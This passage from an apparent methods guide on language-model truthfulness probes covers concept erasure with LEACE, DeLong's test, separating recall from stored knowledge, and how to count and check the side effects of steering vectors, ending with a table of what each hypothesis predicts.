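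He and colleagues also propose a version of LEACE that avoids this distortion. Adapted to this problem, it would remove the difference between confident and unsure answers separately within the right answers and within the wrong ones, while keeping the difference between right and wrong. This would erase a signal that reflects only confidence and preserve one that reflects only truth. In a test on chest X-rays, a linear probe regained most of the accuracy it had lost with ordinary LEACE. Unlike ordinary LEACE, this version has to be fitted on answers already graded as right or wrong.

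### Comparing with another model, and with recall

To test whether the probe tracks question difficulty, the researcher compares it with a probe trained on another model's hidden states, both on all questions and on those where the two models disagree. DeLong's test is suitable for this comparison. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test divides the difference between two AUROCs by an estimate of that difference's standard error, and allows for correlation between the AUROCs.

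Equal performance is evidence for the difficulty reading only if the text contains just the question. If the text also contains the answer, the outside model may have stored the relevant fact, and its probe could use that to detect a wrong answer.

None of these tests separates recall from stored knowledge. To do that, the researcher can block the model's attention to the subject, as Cheang and colleagues did, and label each confident error by whether it depends on the subject. The researcher can then check whether the probe scores the subject-dependent errors as high as correct answers of equal confidence.

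### Counting the effects of steering

A single truthfulness score can hide opposite effects on the number of right answers. Suppose a model answers 600 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to another 100. One steering vector turns 60 wrong answers into right ones. Another turns 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones into "I don't know". If "I don't know" counts as truthful, both vectors raise truthfulness from 70% to 76%, but the first raises the number of right answers to 660 and the second lowers it to 560. Researchers should therefore report how many answers move between each pair of categories, split the errors by whether the model knows the fact, as *HACK* does, and compare the results with those for random vectors of the same length.

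They should also check what else the vector changes. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this into three criteria:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. For truth steering, right answers should stay right, and the model should still decline questions it can't answer.
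- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change of conditions, such as a misleading sentence in the prompt.

Steering failed the third criterion in their own experiments, and none of the 12 earlier works they reviewed had tested it. Vectors that made models follow the text in their prompt more faithfully left their answers largely intact when the prompt had no such text, but made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

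### What each reading predicts

The table applies only if the researcher has dealt with noise in the confidence measures. For the last row, later layers must also use the direction.

| Test | Truth or stored knowledge | Recall | Confidence | Question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC within confidence bands | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 if recalled answers are right more often than equally confident guesses | 0.5 | Above 0.5 across questions, 0.5 within one question |
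| Adding the probe's score to confidence | Better prediction | Better prediction under the same condition | No improvement | Better prediction across questions |
| Erasing confidence separately among right and wrong answers | AUROC changes little | AUROC falls as far as recall and confidence overlap | AUROC falls to about 0.5 | AUROC falls as far as difficulty and confidence overlap |
| Question-only probe on another model | Does worse where the models store different facts | Does worse where the models recall different things | Does worse where the models' confidence differs | Does about as well |
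| Confident errors that depend on the subject | Score below right answers if the model stores the right fact | Score as high as right answers | Score as high as equally confident right answers | Score depends only on the question |
| Steering toward "true" | Some wrong answers on stored facts become right | Strong associations win more often, right or wrong | Fewer withheld answers, few corrections | No consistent change |
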